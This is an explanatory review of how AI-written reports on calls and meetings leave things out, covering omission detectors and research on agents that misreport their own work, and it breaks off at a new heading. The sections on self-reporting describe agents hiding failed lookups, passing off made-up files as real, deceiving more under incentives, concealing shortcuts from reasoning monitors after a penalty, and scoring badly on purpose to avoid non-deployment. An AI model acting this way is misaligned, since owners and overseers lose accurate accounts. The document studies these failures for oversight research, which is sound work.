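A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. One judge rated the incomplete note lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same rating in 63%. Ties count as half, so its score was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

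Fox and colleagues compared eight simple judges. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for missing information. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and was run either once or eight times. The eight scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing facts.

Outside a test, a judge sees a single note, with no complete version to compare it with. On single notes, the judge that scored best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes and 6.5% of the complete ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random. Some of the yes-or-no judges flagged about 42% of incomplete notes, but also 32% of complete ones.

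Rewording the prompt, taking repeated votes and using an automatic prompt optimiser didn't produce a usable detector under the same settings. Giving one judge more room to reason raised its score on missing facts from 0.57 to 0.67, but its scores on added and altered facts rose too, so it was still worse at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues point to an explanation from AbsenceBench, an earlier test of language models, that a model's attention selects relevant text and an omission leaves no text to select. Doctors may not share this weakness. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, they caught omissions about as often as plain errors, between a quarter and a third of each.

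The main results come from one GPT model. A Gemini judge had the same gap in paired scores, but when it also checked for missing information, it flagged about 20% of incomplete notes and 2% of complete ones. Stronger judges may therefore detect more omissions without a redesign.

### Starting from the record

What helped most was to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with many questions of the form "Does the note mention this?". The method has four steps:

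1. List the points in the record, one fact at a time, without looking at the report.
2. Rate how much each point matters to the reader.
3. Look for each point in the report.
4. Rank the missing points by importance and show the top ones, with the words from the record.

The supply call's report reads "Agreed: 30-day terms, delivery in March." With invented ratings out of 10, the method would work like this:

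| Point in the record | Importance | In the report? | Rank among missing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delegate accepted 30-day payment | 9 | Yes | |
| The acceptance depends on the owner's confirmation | 10 | No | 1 |
| The supplier offered delivery in March | 8 | Yes | |
| The colleague ruled out March because two drivers left | 9 | No | 2 |
| Larger orders are getting better prices | 6 | No | 3 |
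| Someone searched for an old invoice | 1 | No | 4 |

The owner could read the top three in seconds. But the result, like a faithfulness score, depends on how finely the first step divides the facts. If that step misses the colleague's objection, later steps can't recover it.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this approach. Their pipeline uses separate language model calls. One call extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without access to the note. An audit then removes weak entries and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A further stage checks each remaining fact against the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

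The other version is a single long prompt, written by the automatic optimiser, that tells the judge to list the facts and then check each one. It detected little until the researchers gave the model enough room to carry out the instructions. This version flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10.

| Method | Paired score, added or altered facts | Paired score, missing facts | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
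|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, support only, score out of 10 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% | $0.004 |
| Simple judge, also looks for gaps, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| List-and-check prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The prompt's flagging rates come from a majority vote over three runs. The prompt catches more omissions than the pipeline for about a tenth of the price, but it gives the reader only a number below 10, so they have to search the transcript for the reason. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, but it is poor at detecting invented facts because an invention doesn't remove anything from the list. It therefore needs to be used with an ordinary judge.

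In a smaller test, the pipeline's list helped a judge detect missing facts mainly when the judge ruled on each fact separately. A simple judge scored 0.57. Adding the list to its prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

Averaging those verdicts also discards much of the information. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and incomplete ones 92.9%, because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes the total. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of incomplete notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. The shop owner should therefore prefer a list of missing points to a coverage percentage.

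Both versions usually missed the omission when the note repeated the removed fact elsewhere in other words. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the prompt flagged four. These omissions do less harm because a careful reader can still find the fact, but the remaining mention was usually under a different heading. A report on the supply call might list "30-day terms agreed" under "Decisions" and "owner to confirm terms" under "Next steps". A checker would find the condition and pass the report, but an owner who read only the decisions would think the deal was done.

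Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation tools and designed the pipeline themselves. They released the test pairs and prompts, so others can check the results. A physician co-author reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which system had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

### Learning what matters

The audit that grades importance accounts for 71% of the pipeline's cost. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) replace that kind of grading with a small model that learns from doctors' past summaries. They had GPT-5-mini label each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions by whether the doctor's summary of that stay reflected it. The small model learned to predict those labels.

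For a new admission, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the record. A language model then looks for the top 100 in the AI-written summary, and any it can't find become candidate omissions. A check takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13. A pipeline that uses a language model to rate every sentence costs about six times as much.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each system for 25 admissions, without knowing which system had produced them.

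| Verdict on 250 candidates from each system | OmitEHR | Language model rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful omission, according to at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Meaningful omission, according to both | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |

OmitEHR was clearly better at choosing what to show. The absolute rates are less certain because the clinicians disagreed about half of the 141 candidates, and the review included no decoys, such as facts already in the summary, to test how readily they would call anything an omission. A tendency to say yes would have helped both systems, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

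The review also doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, since nobody searched the full records for them. OmitEHR checks only the 100 sentences it ranks highest, and on average these included just 52% of the sentences labelled as important.

A small shop doesn't have thousands of old call summaries to train a model on, so its owner would have to rely on the mandate. A company with years of sales calls and staff notes might have enough, but a model trained on them would also learn the note-takers' habits. If the note-takers deliberately left disputes out of the minutes, the model would learn that disputes don't matter.

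### Changing one fact in the record

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a summary contains one particular fact. Someone else has to choose the fact. The method changes it in the record, keeps the summary the same, and measures how much less likely a language model finds the summary:

change = average log-probability of the summary's words given the original record − the same average given the altered record

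Strictly, the average is over tokens rather than whole words. Suppose the program changes "if the owner confirms" to "if the accountant confirms" in the record. A report that says "30-day terms, if the owner confirms" then fits the record less well, and its average might fall from −1.20 to −1.45, a change of 0.25. The report "Agreed: 30-day terms" omits the condition, so its average might fall only from −1.10 to −1.12. This small change of 0.02 suggests an omission. The method averages the results of up to three replacements to reduce the effect of one odd choice.

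Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without it. The facts included reasons for decisions, quantities and 24 qualifications. The qualifications are close to the conditions an owner needs. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a random summary without its fact gets a higher omission score than a random summary with its fact, where 0.5 is chance. The method's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83 with four small open models, compared with 0.64 for the best other method tested. When the researchers altered a different fact instead, AUROC fell to about 0.54, so the method responds to the chosen fact.

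The method is also sensitive to wording, since paraphrasing the fact made some summaries less likely too. Subtracting that effect lowered the scores for single replacements from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. A report that says "pending approval from the shop" might therefore appear to omit the condition "if the owner confirms", because the two phrases share few words. Deleting the fact from the record worked about as well as replacing it, which would make the method easier to use.

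OmitEHR mainly contributes a way to choose which points to look for in a report, and it relies on an ordinary language model to search for them. COVERAGE-TRACE could do that search, but it needs a model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in the necessary form. Nobody has tested the two together. The owner needs a ranked list of points more urgently than a way to search for them, because an owner who already knew about the condition could search the report for it.

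### The price of catching more

A detector can always catch more omissions by flagging more reports. When Fox and colleagues had their pipeline flag notes missing any fact graded as critical or supporting, rather than only critical facts, it caught 59.0% of incomplete notes, up from 24.6%. But it also flagged 35.7% of complete notes, since a good note leaves out many minor facts.

Suppose 40 of 100 reports lack something important and detectors perform on them as they did on the constructed notes:

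| Detector | Incomplete reports flagged | Complete reports flagged | Share of unflagged reports that are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, critical facts only | 10 | 2 | 34% |
| List-and-check prompt | 15 | 4 | 31% |
| Pipeline, critical and supporting facts | 24 | 21 | 30% |

With the wider rule, nearly half of the flags are false, and an owner who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop reading them. When a report has no flag, the risk falls only from 40% to between 30% and 34%.

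Checklists become stricter in the same way if a summary has to pass every question. If ten questions each independently reject 5% of sound summaries by mistake, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) pass. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, the pass rate for sound summaries fell from 78.4% to 54.9% after Claude Opus revised the checklist and added three questions. One of those, the one the shop owner needs, was whether the summary left out anything that made the rest misleading, such as the condition on a decision.

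The three questions weren't the only cause, because the same revision tightened several other questions. After a second round of revision, the checklist rejected ten more of the 51 sound summaries than it had at the start and caught only two more of the 49 faulty ones. But human labelers counted a summary as sound if it was factually consistent, even if it omitted something, so some of the rejected summaries may have lacked information an absent reader would want.

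Automatic revision can also remove a useful check. In another test, language models graded security reports against a short inventory of computer systems. One checklist included a question about whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory, and models using it caught all 12 omissions that the checklist's writer hadn't anticipated. Claude Opus then revised the checklist for four rounds in two separate runs and deleted the question in nearly every case, once calling it "vague". With the revised checklists, the models caught three of the 12 in one run and one in the other. The open question probably worked because the inventory was already a list, whereas a judge with a long transcript has to make the list first. In either case, someone should test a revised checklist on reports with known omissions before relying on it.

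### Untested on negotiations

Results from constructed notes don't carry over even to other clinical notes. Fox and colleagues ran both detectors on 261 notes written by three commercial products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those without a verified error. The prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier review missed. After the researchers reset the prompt's threshold on the real notes, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A vendor would need to have people find omissions in a sample of its own meeting reports, then reset the threshold on that sample.

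The evidence from meetings is limited. Zou et al. and Karkehabadi et al. used the same public collection of meetings, and COVERAGE-TRACE used at most 3,500 characters of each record, or perhaps four minutes of talk. None of these studies tested a negotiation or a report by an AI that had taken part in the conversation.

Importance is probably harder to rate in a negotiation than in medicine, where every doctor cares about an allergy. Even in medicine, two models that graded clinical details without written rules agreed little more than chance would predict (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Another pair of models, given written rules, reached 0.66. A company could write similar rules for calls that grade every condition, refusal, date and sum of money as critical. Those rules would catch the owner's missing condition and the objection to March, but they would catch the better prices for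 larger orders only if the rules or the mandate made clear that a passing remark about prices counts.

A direct test would be simple to run. People could send delegates to practice negotiations, then read the full transcripts and mark everything they would have wanted to know. Researchers could then count how many of those points were missing from the reports and how many of these omissions each detector found.

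## When the delegate reports on itself

A detector of omissions treats each gap in a report as an accident. That makes sense when the software writing the report has no stake in the conversation, but a delegate reporting on its own call has one, because the owner uses the report to judge how well the delegate did.

Suppose the supplier asks how many cases the shop sold last spring. The delegate looks for the figure in the shop's sales system, gets an error message, and says "about 400". The supplier bases a price on that number. A candid report would include the line "The sales system didn't open, so I guessed 400." If the delegate instead writes "Gave the supplier last spring's sales figures", the owner has no reason to worry. The transcript doesn't help much either, because it contains "about 400" but not the failed lookup.

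### Claiming more success than the record supports

Researchers have long studied how employees hide bad news from their managers. Software agents do something similar, and Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, call it upward deception. Let *g* be the goal the user sets, *τ* the full history of what the agent did and observed, and *R* its final report. A function Φ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, judging from either the history or the report. The report is deceptive when

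Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

Because Φ is always 0 or 1, this happens only when the report indicates success and the history shows failure. If the owner's mandate was to secure 30-day terms and delivery in March, the report "Agreed: 30-day terms, delivery in March" scores 1 and the call scores 0. The report is deceptive by this definition, whatever caused the error.

The definition also excludes some important omissions. Suppose the delegate secures both goals but also tells the supplier that the shop has no other source of stock, and its report leaves that out. Both scores are 1, so the definition doesn't apply, even though the remark could weaken the owner's position for years.

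To measure how often agents do this, Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, because a tool was broken or a file was missing or useless. They gave the tasks to 11 models and used GPT-5 to judge whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

| What went wrong | What counted against the agent | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't open the file | It answered without mentioning the failure | 63% | 27.5–97.5% |
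| The file lacked the necessary information | It answered without saying so | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder | It used the other file without saying so | 54% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | It didn't mention the failed download | 72% | 30–97.5% |
| The file didn't exist online | It didn't mention the failed download | 61% | 0–82.5% |

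In the two download tasks, agents also made up the missing file, saved it under the requested name and passed it off as the real one, in 22% and 45% of cases on average. GPT-5 often made up a file too, but it usually noted that the content was synthetic, which counted as honest. It was the model that scored 0 in the last row. But when it had no download tool, it failed to say so in 72.5% of cases.

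These tasks involved files rather than conversations, and all the models are from 2025 or earlier. But the user sees only the final report, as does an owner whose delegate takes a call. The delegate can also run into a broken tool, or quote last year's price list because this year's won't open.

Guo and colleagues then told three of the models not to guess and to report anything unusual. The share of hidden failures on the file-reading tasks fell from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. They call these reductions limited, but two of the three rates fell by more than half. The owner should put this instruction in the mandate, though with these models between a quarter and a half of the failures would still go unreported.

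The required form of the answer also mattered. Many tasks required the agent to pick one of several options or reply only in a fixed data format. Without that requirement, hidden failures on the first two kinds of task fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Fixed headings in a meeting report can lead the delegate to omit an objection, and they may also lead it to omit that a lookup failed, so the report should include a heading for guesses and failures.

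### Whether "deception" is the right word

Guo and colleagues define deception by its result. They don't claim to have shown that the agent was trying to make someone believe something false, which is what the word ordinarily means. They suggest two causes. Training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and an error message reaches the agent as ordinary text that doesn't force it to stop. The effect of the answer format fits this explanation. A multiple-choice question has no option for "the file wouldn't open", so whoever wrote the question is partly to blame.

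But "mistake" is too weak a word. In the published logs, an agent looking for a patient's dose of the drug Xarelto printed "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The failed search was in the text the model was working from, so ignorance can't explain the answer, but that doesn't show the model aimed to mislead anyone. It may have given the most complete-looking answer, as its training had rewarded it for doing.

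A better test of motive keeps the facts of a task the same and changes what the agent stands to gain. If misreporting came only from poor ability, giving the agent a reason to mislead should make little difference. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *DECEPEVAL*. They define deception more strictly, as false or misleading statements or actions an agent produces in pursuit of its objectives.

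What the owner should do depends on the cause. A better template can fix a report that had no room for bad news. If the delegate's reports become more favorable whenever success is worth more, the owner needs an account from another source.

### Giving the agent a reason to report success

DecepEval has 1,532 tasks in 28 professional fields, each in two versions with identical facts. The neutral version states ordinary requirements. The other adds one of four conditions:

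- pressure, such as an editor's warning that a missed deadline means possible replacement
- an incentive, such as a ranking or reward
- an opportunity, such as a system that checks only whether the attachments are complete
- a conflict, such as a department that also wants to preserve its original conclusion

The agents always received the relevant facts, including explicit error messages. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read what each agent had said and done and classified it as deceptive or not. The nine models included Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6-Sol and Grok 4.5, all released in 2026.

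| Tasks | Neutral version, average | With an added condition, average | Lowest and highest with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% | 27% (GLM 5.3-Flash), 81% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| Programming | 10% | 37% | 11% (GLM 5.3-Flash), 68% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Long tasks in which the facts change | 31% | 87% | 48% (GPT 5.6-Sol), nearly 100% (Grok 4.5) |

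The long tasks most resemble a negotiation because new facts keep arriving and the agent has to correct what it said or recorded earlier. Grok 4.5 was deceptive in only 3% of the neutral long tasks, so a company that ran no other tests would have thought it very reliable.

Xu and colleagues also compared the four conditions on tasks with tools. Incentives produced the highest deception rate in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the lowest in seven. A mandate that promises the delegate a better rating for closing the deal may therefore cause more deception than one that threatens to replace it. In Claude Opus 5, the only model they tested with the conditions combined, the deception rate fell from 58.7% with an incentive alone to 19.3% with all four conditions, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57%. They think the combination made the manipulation obvious. If so, a mild, reasonable-sounding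 incentive is more likely to lead the model to deceive than obvious manipulation is.

The 87% figure can't be taken as the rate for ordinary calls, because the researchers designed the conditions to encourage deception, and the department that wants its old conclusion preserved comes close to ordering it. Some scenarios also seem to involve misleading an outsider for the user's benefit, such as preparing an application that lacks required data, whereas the owner worries that the delegate will mislead the owner. But the rise between versions partly answers the question about motive, because the same model with the same facts misreported far more often when something depended on the result.

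The rates also varied by field. With an added condition, agents were deceptive in about 37% of software engineering tasks but in 73 to 74% of tasks in medicine, law and finance. Xu and colleagues suggest that executable tests expose false claims about code, whereas checking a legal or financial claim means piecing together evidence from many steps. Phone calls also lack executable tests, so a delegate's claims about them may be hard to check too.

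### When the delegate chooses what to leave out

The earlier calculation of how much the principal can infer when a report mentions no dispute assumed that disputes are left out by accident. Economists have a theory for the case where someone chooses what to disclose. The Stanford accounting scholar Kevin Smith explains it in lecture notes (Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*), starting from a result that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached in 1981.

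Suppose students have grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0 and can prove them to an employer. If only those above 3.8 do so, the employer will assume that the others average 2.9. A student with a 3.5 then gains by showing proof. Once everyone above 2.9 does, the employer will assume that the rest average 2.45, so students just below 2.9 will want to disclose too. This continues until the employer takes silence to mean a 2.0 and nobody gains by hiding a grade.

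On the supply call, an owner who knows that the delegate has evidence about delivery would read silence as very bad news, so the delegate would gain nothing by leaving the evidence out. This argument holds only if nobody can fake the evidence, disclosing it is no burden, and the owner knows it exists.

The last condition often fails. The owner doesn't know whether anyone mentioned volume prices, so a report may omit them because the subject never came up. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied this problem for company managers who may or may not have news. Let *q* be the chance that the delegate has news on a point, and suppose that news is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (worst for the delegate) to 1 (best). The delegate discloses news above a cut-off *T* and hides the rest.

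The cut-off has to equal the value that the owner assumes on hearing nothing. If it were higher, the delegate would do better by disclosing some of what it hides. Silence can come about in two ways. With chance 1 − *q* there is no evidence, and the news averages ½. With chance *qT* there is evidence below the cut-off, and the news averages *T*/2. The owner's assumption is the weighted average:

*T* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *qT* × *T*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qT*]

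For *q* = ½ this reduces to *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, so *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In general:

*T* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*))

| Chance that the delegate has evidence | It hides news below | Reports silent on the point | Silent reports that hide something | All reports that hide something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
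| 100% | 0 | 0% | – | 0% |

When the chance that the delegate has evidence rises from 50% to 90%, it has to disclose more of the middling news, but it still hides something in about as many reports because it has evidence to hide more often. Most of the benefit comes when the evidence is nearly certain to exist, so a log that covers nine points in ten would help much less than a complete one.

A complete log sets *q* to 1 and, just as important, lets the owner know that *q* is 1. The log has to include the words on the call, failed lookups, and the moments when the delegate stayed silent. The system has to write it automatically, since a delegate that can edit its own log can fake evidence, as the agents with the made-up files did. If a report left out prices, the owner could then search the log for them, and the omission would no longer protect the delegate.

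Even then, some bad news could stay out of the report. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Smith also covers, disclosure has a cost *c*. With the same evenly spread news, the cut-off is 2*c*, so a cost of 0.1 keeps everything below 0.2 hidden. For a delegate, limited space in a 250-word report might have a similar effect. An explicit duty to report everything isn't a complete answer either. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms with such a duty still weigh the penalty for breaking it against the gain. The duty would then work only as well as the owner's checks.

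The theory is about people and firms, and it doesn't predict even their behaviour perfectly. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than its models can explain, perhaps to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. A language model has no share price to defend, but if its training rewards favourable reports, it may come to leave out the same things as a manager who does.

### A separate reporter

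The most direct remedy is to have a second model with no stake in the call write the report from the record, as the one-sided summaries of Swiss court judgments already suggested.

DecepEval offers indirect evidence that this can work. The judge model read each agent's words and actions, and it agreed with the combined verdict of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases. Most disagreements involved subtle concealment, to which the judge was more sensitive than the reviewers. A model that can spot a misleading account this well should be able to avoid copying one. But the judge had a rubric and the facts of the task, and it only had to classify what it read. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured how many hidden failures remain when a separate model writes the reports.

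On the supply call, the reporter would need the log of the delegate's actions as well as the transcript and the mandate. The log shows that the sales system returned an error seconds before the delegate said "about 400", so the reporter can tell the owner that the figure was probably a guess. The transcript alone would show only a number stated with confidence. The reporter should also work without the delegate's own summary, because a draft that opens with "30-day terms agreed" could influence the rest of the report.

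A separate reporter can't recover what the delegate never wrote down. If the delegate confused the March order with the April one when it accepted a price, the transcript shows only the price. Like any summariser, the reporter may also leave out important points by accident. Its independence depends on how the vendor trains it. If customers give higher ratings to cheerful reports and the vendor trains on those ratings, the reporter could acquire the same slant as the delegate.

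### A penalty that taught silence

Developers could instead try to train the bad behaviour out of the delegate. The obvious method is to lower the model's reward whenever its text shows it guessing or taking a shortcut. Google discovered the effect of this by accident, when a penalty its developers had meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering.

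Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

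If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. That would be four times as many shortcuts hidden from a reader of the reasoning. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this run as an example of why.

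A report to a principal isn't the same as private reasoning, so the numbers don't carry over, but the mechanism easily could. Suppose owners give one star to reports that say "I guessed the sales figure" and five stars to reports that don't mention the guess. A vendor that trains on those ratings would reward delegates for not mentioning guesses, and the delegates would keep guessing.

Rewards based on automatic checks can also teach a model to make claims it can't support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to predict before training when this will happen, and a training schedule that avoids it. The experiments used small open models on programming, school mathematics and a synthetic task, so the method may not work for larger models or for open-ended work such as a negotiation.

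### Rewarding the admission

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it earned by cheating and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

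A confession for the supply call might look like this:

| What the mandate asked for | Confession |
|---|---|
| Accept 30 days only if the owner confirms | Done; the acceptance included the condition |
| Give the supplier accurate information | Not done; the sales lookup failed and 400 was a guess |
| Get a firm date in March | Not done; the colleague ruled out March and I didn't ask about other dates |
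| Uncertain | Whether "We'll probably manage" was an offer |

This would be more useful to the owner than most summaries of the call.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8% if it broke them in half of all cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

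*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the team, argues that a model has less reason to cheat on its confession than on the task, because telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick is more likely to succeed. In the confession, the model can point to the trick, which a judge can easily check. If admitting the trick convinces the judge more than half the time, and denying it would succeed only half the time, the model does better by admitting it.

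One OpenAI experiment supports them. It used a weak judge to train the model on a task that required sentences of exact lengths, such as 12 words and then 18. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge accepted the false count. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all its failures.

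The argument is much weaker when a confession lists no problems. To check that, a judge would have to search the original work for every possible problem, which is the difficult job confessions were supposed to avoid. The owner can therefore put a good deal of trust in an admission like "400 was a guess" but less in a list with no problems. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess honestly when asked about a problem but not when nobody thought to ask. If the mandate doesn't mention volume prices, a confession built around the mandate will probably omit them too.

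Training also didn't improve every kind of confession. In a later run, the trained model more often stated plainly that it had broken an instruction, and less often said it wasn't sure, than it had before training. But it apparently did worse on a test where it had a reason to score badly on purpose, because a high score would keep the company from deploying it. In most of the missed cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say why.

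An owner can't train the delegate but can ask any delegate for the same kind of list. The results before training suggest that an ordinary model would admit less and hedge more, but would seldom confess to things it hadn't done, so the list would do little harm beyond the extra reading.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a design between a confession and a separate reporter. The honest reporter is a small set of extra weights that the system switches on only for the report, so training it can't change how the delegate behaves on a call. Confession training, by contrast, adjusts the weights that the delegate uses on the call. The paper also describes earlier research in which models that learned to admit simple factual mistakes also admitted hidden aims in other tests, so a habit of admission may spread beyond the cases that a developer trains.

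| Who writes the account | What it can draw on | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate, as an ordinary report | Everything the delegate processed | It claims success that the record doesn't support |
| The delegate, as a trained confession | The same | It misses mistakes the delegate didn't notice and questions nobody asked |
| A separate model | The transcript, the mandate and the log | It can't see a misunderstanding that left no trace, and it omits things by accident |

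A confession and a separate report have different weaknesses, so the owner could have both, with the confession attached as a short list. The reporter should finish its draft before it sees the confession. If the delegate confesses to a guess that the draft presents as a fact, the owner knows which line to check first. If the log contains an error that the delegate left out, the owner learns that its confessions can be incomplete before sending it to the next call.

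## What principals notice and check

A principal still has to read even a good report, decide how far to trust it and notice if something is missing. Most of the evidence on how people do this comes from readers in similar positions, such as employees catching up on a missed meeting or doctors signing AI-written notes of their own consultations.

### Catching up on a missed meeting

In 2023, Microsoft asked 60 employees to catch up on a recorded 35-minute meeting and write an email of 200 to 300 words about it. Microsoft had scripted the meeting, in which four employees discussed a team offsite, and included debate, crosstalk and digressions to make it realistic. One group used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and the other had the recording and a transcript.

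People with Copilot finished their emails in 11 minutes and 13 seconds. Those without it took 42 minutes and 34 seconds, enough time to play the 35-minute recording once and then write. Emails written with Copilot contained 11 of the 15 details that Microsoft was looking for, and those written without it contained 12.

For an absent principal, whether saving 31 minutes is worth losing one detail depends on which detail is lost, but Microsoft counted all 15 equally. Even people with the full recording and transcript left out three details, though some may have done so on purpose to keep the email short.

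The reported time saving is probably too high, because Microsoft didn't assign people to the groups at random. The Copilot group already had the tool and may have been keener on it or more practised. Edelman (2024), in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, describes a randomised test with 147 freelancers in which Copilot made meeting recaps only 19% faster, with no significant change in accuracy. Copilot users in that test misjudged even how much time it saved them. Over all the tasks, they thought they had saved 36 minutes, but the comparison with the other group suggested 12.

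Edelman also reports two experiments with native Japanese speakers, who caught up on a missed meeting and then answered questions about it.

| Correct answers | Meeting in Japanese | Meeting in English |
|---|---|---|
| With Copilot's recap | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| With ordinary video | 94.8% | 83.8% |

The recap removed most of the mistakes for the English meeting, but the difference for the Japanese meeting could be chance. An owner whose supplier speaks another language may therefore learn more from a report than from the recording.

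Tests like these make the reader's job easier in one way, because people learn from the question that a point exists and matters. Nobody asks the shop owner "Who objected to March?", so the owner has no reason to look for an objection.

If people trusted recaps to replace a meeting, they might start arriving late, leaving early or staying away. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in a field experiment that randomly gave Copilot to half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Before the experiment, workers joined more than five minutes late or left more than five minutes early in about 31% of their meetings. Access to Copilot raised that share by half a percentage point, or one more such meeting every ten weeks for someone with 20 meetings a week. The estimate for regular users was about twice as large but not statistically significant,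 and total time in meetings didn't change significantly either.

In 2023 and 2024, these workers still mostly attended. They were using a new tool that few of their colleagues had, and habits may have changed since. The data also didn't cover the content of anyone's work, so they can't show whether people who left early ever read about what they missed.

### When people check an AI's work

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples, and by that they mostly meant checking and improving the AI's output.

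People were less likely to think critically the more they trusted the AI with the task. Each extra point on the confidence scale was associated with half the odds, so someone with a 60% chance of thinking critically would have a 43% chance if their confidence in the AI were one point higher. People who felt more able to do the task themselves, or to evaluate the AI's answer, reported more critical thinking.

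The shop owner knows the trade well enough to judge whether 30-day terms are good for the shop, but can't judge whether anybody agreed to them because they didn't hear the call. If people check less when they feel unable to evaluate an answer, an absent principal may be least likely to check what was agreed, even though that is what most needs checking.

This evidence is only suggestive, because it is self-reported and correlational. Some of the pattern may also be sensible, since people probably trust AI more on tasks it does well, and those tasks need less checking.

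Of the 319 people, 125 checked the output against clear criteria, such as whether it followed their request, and 114 compared it with an outside source. The first method wouldn't help the owner, because the report lists exactly what the mandate asked for and so would pass. Only the second would work, and the owner would have to use the record of the call as the outside source.

Fear of the consequences was the most common reason people gave for taking care, mentioned by 116 people. One pharmacist double-checked an entry for a professional review because a mistake could have led to suspension. Lack of time was one reason people gave for not taking care. An owner who delegated the call to save time already has that reason not to check carefully, though they might do so for a large order.

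People also misjudge which answers need a check. In a user study of a chatbot for company documents, *VizCopilot* (2025) found that participants checked less when a request "felt" simple, and that this feeling was often wrong. "Is delivery still in March?" feels simple, but answering it correctly means combining the supplier's offer with the colleague's refusal. One participant distrusted AI summaries and wanted the tool to point to the exact file with the answer. Links from a report to the record serve the same purpose.

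### Doctors who were in the room

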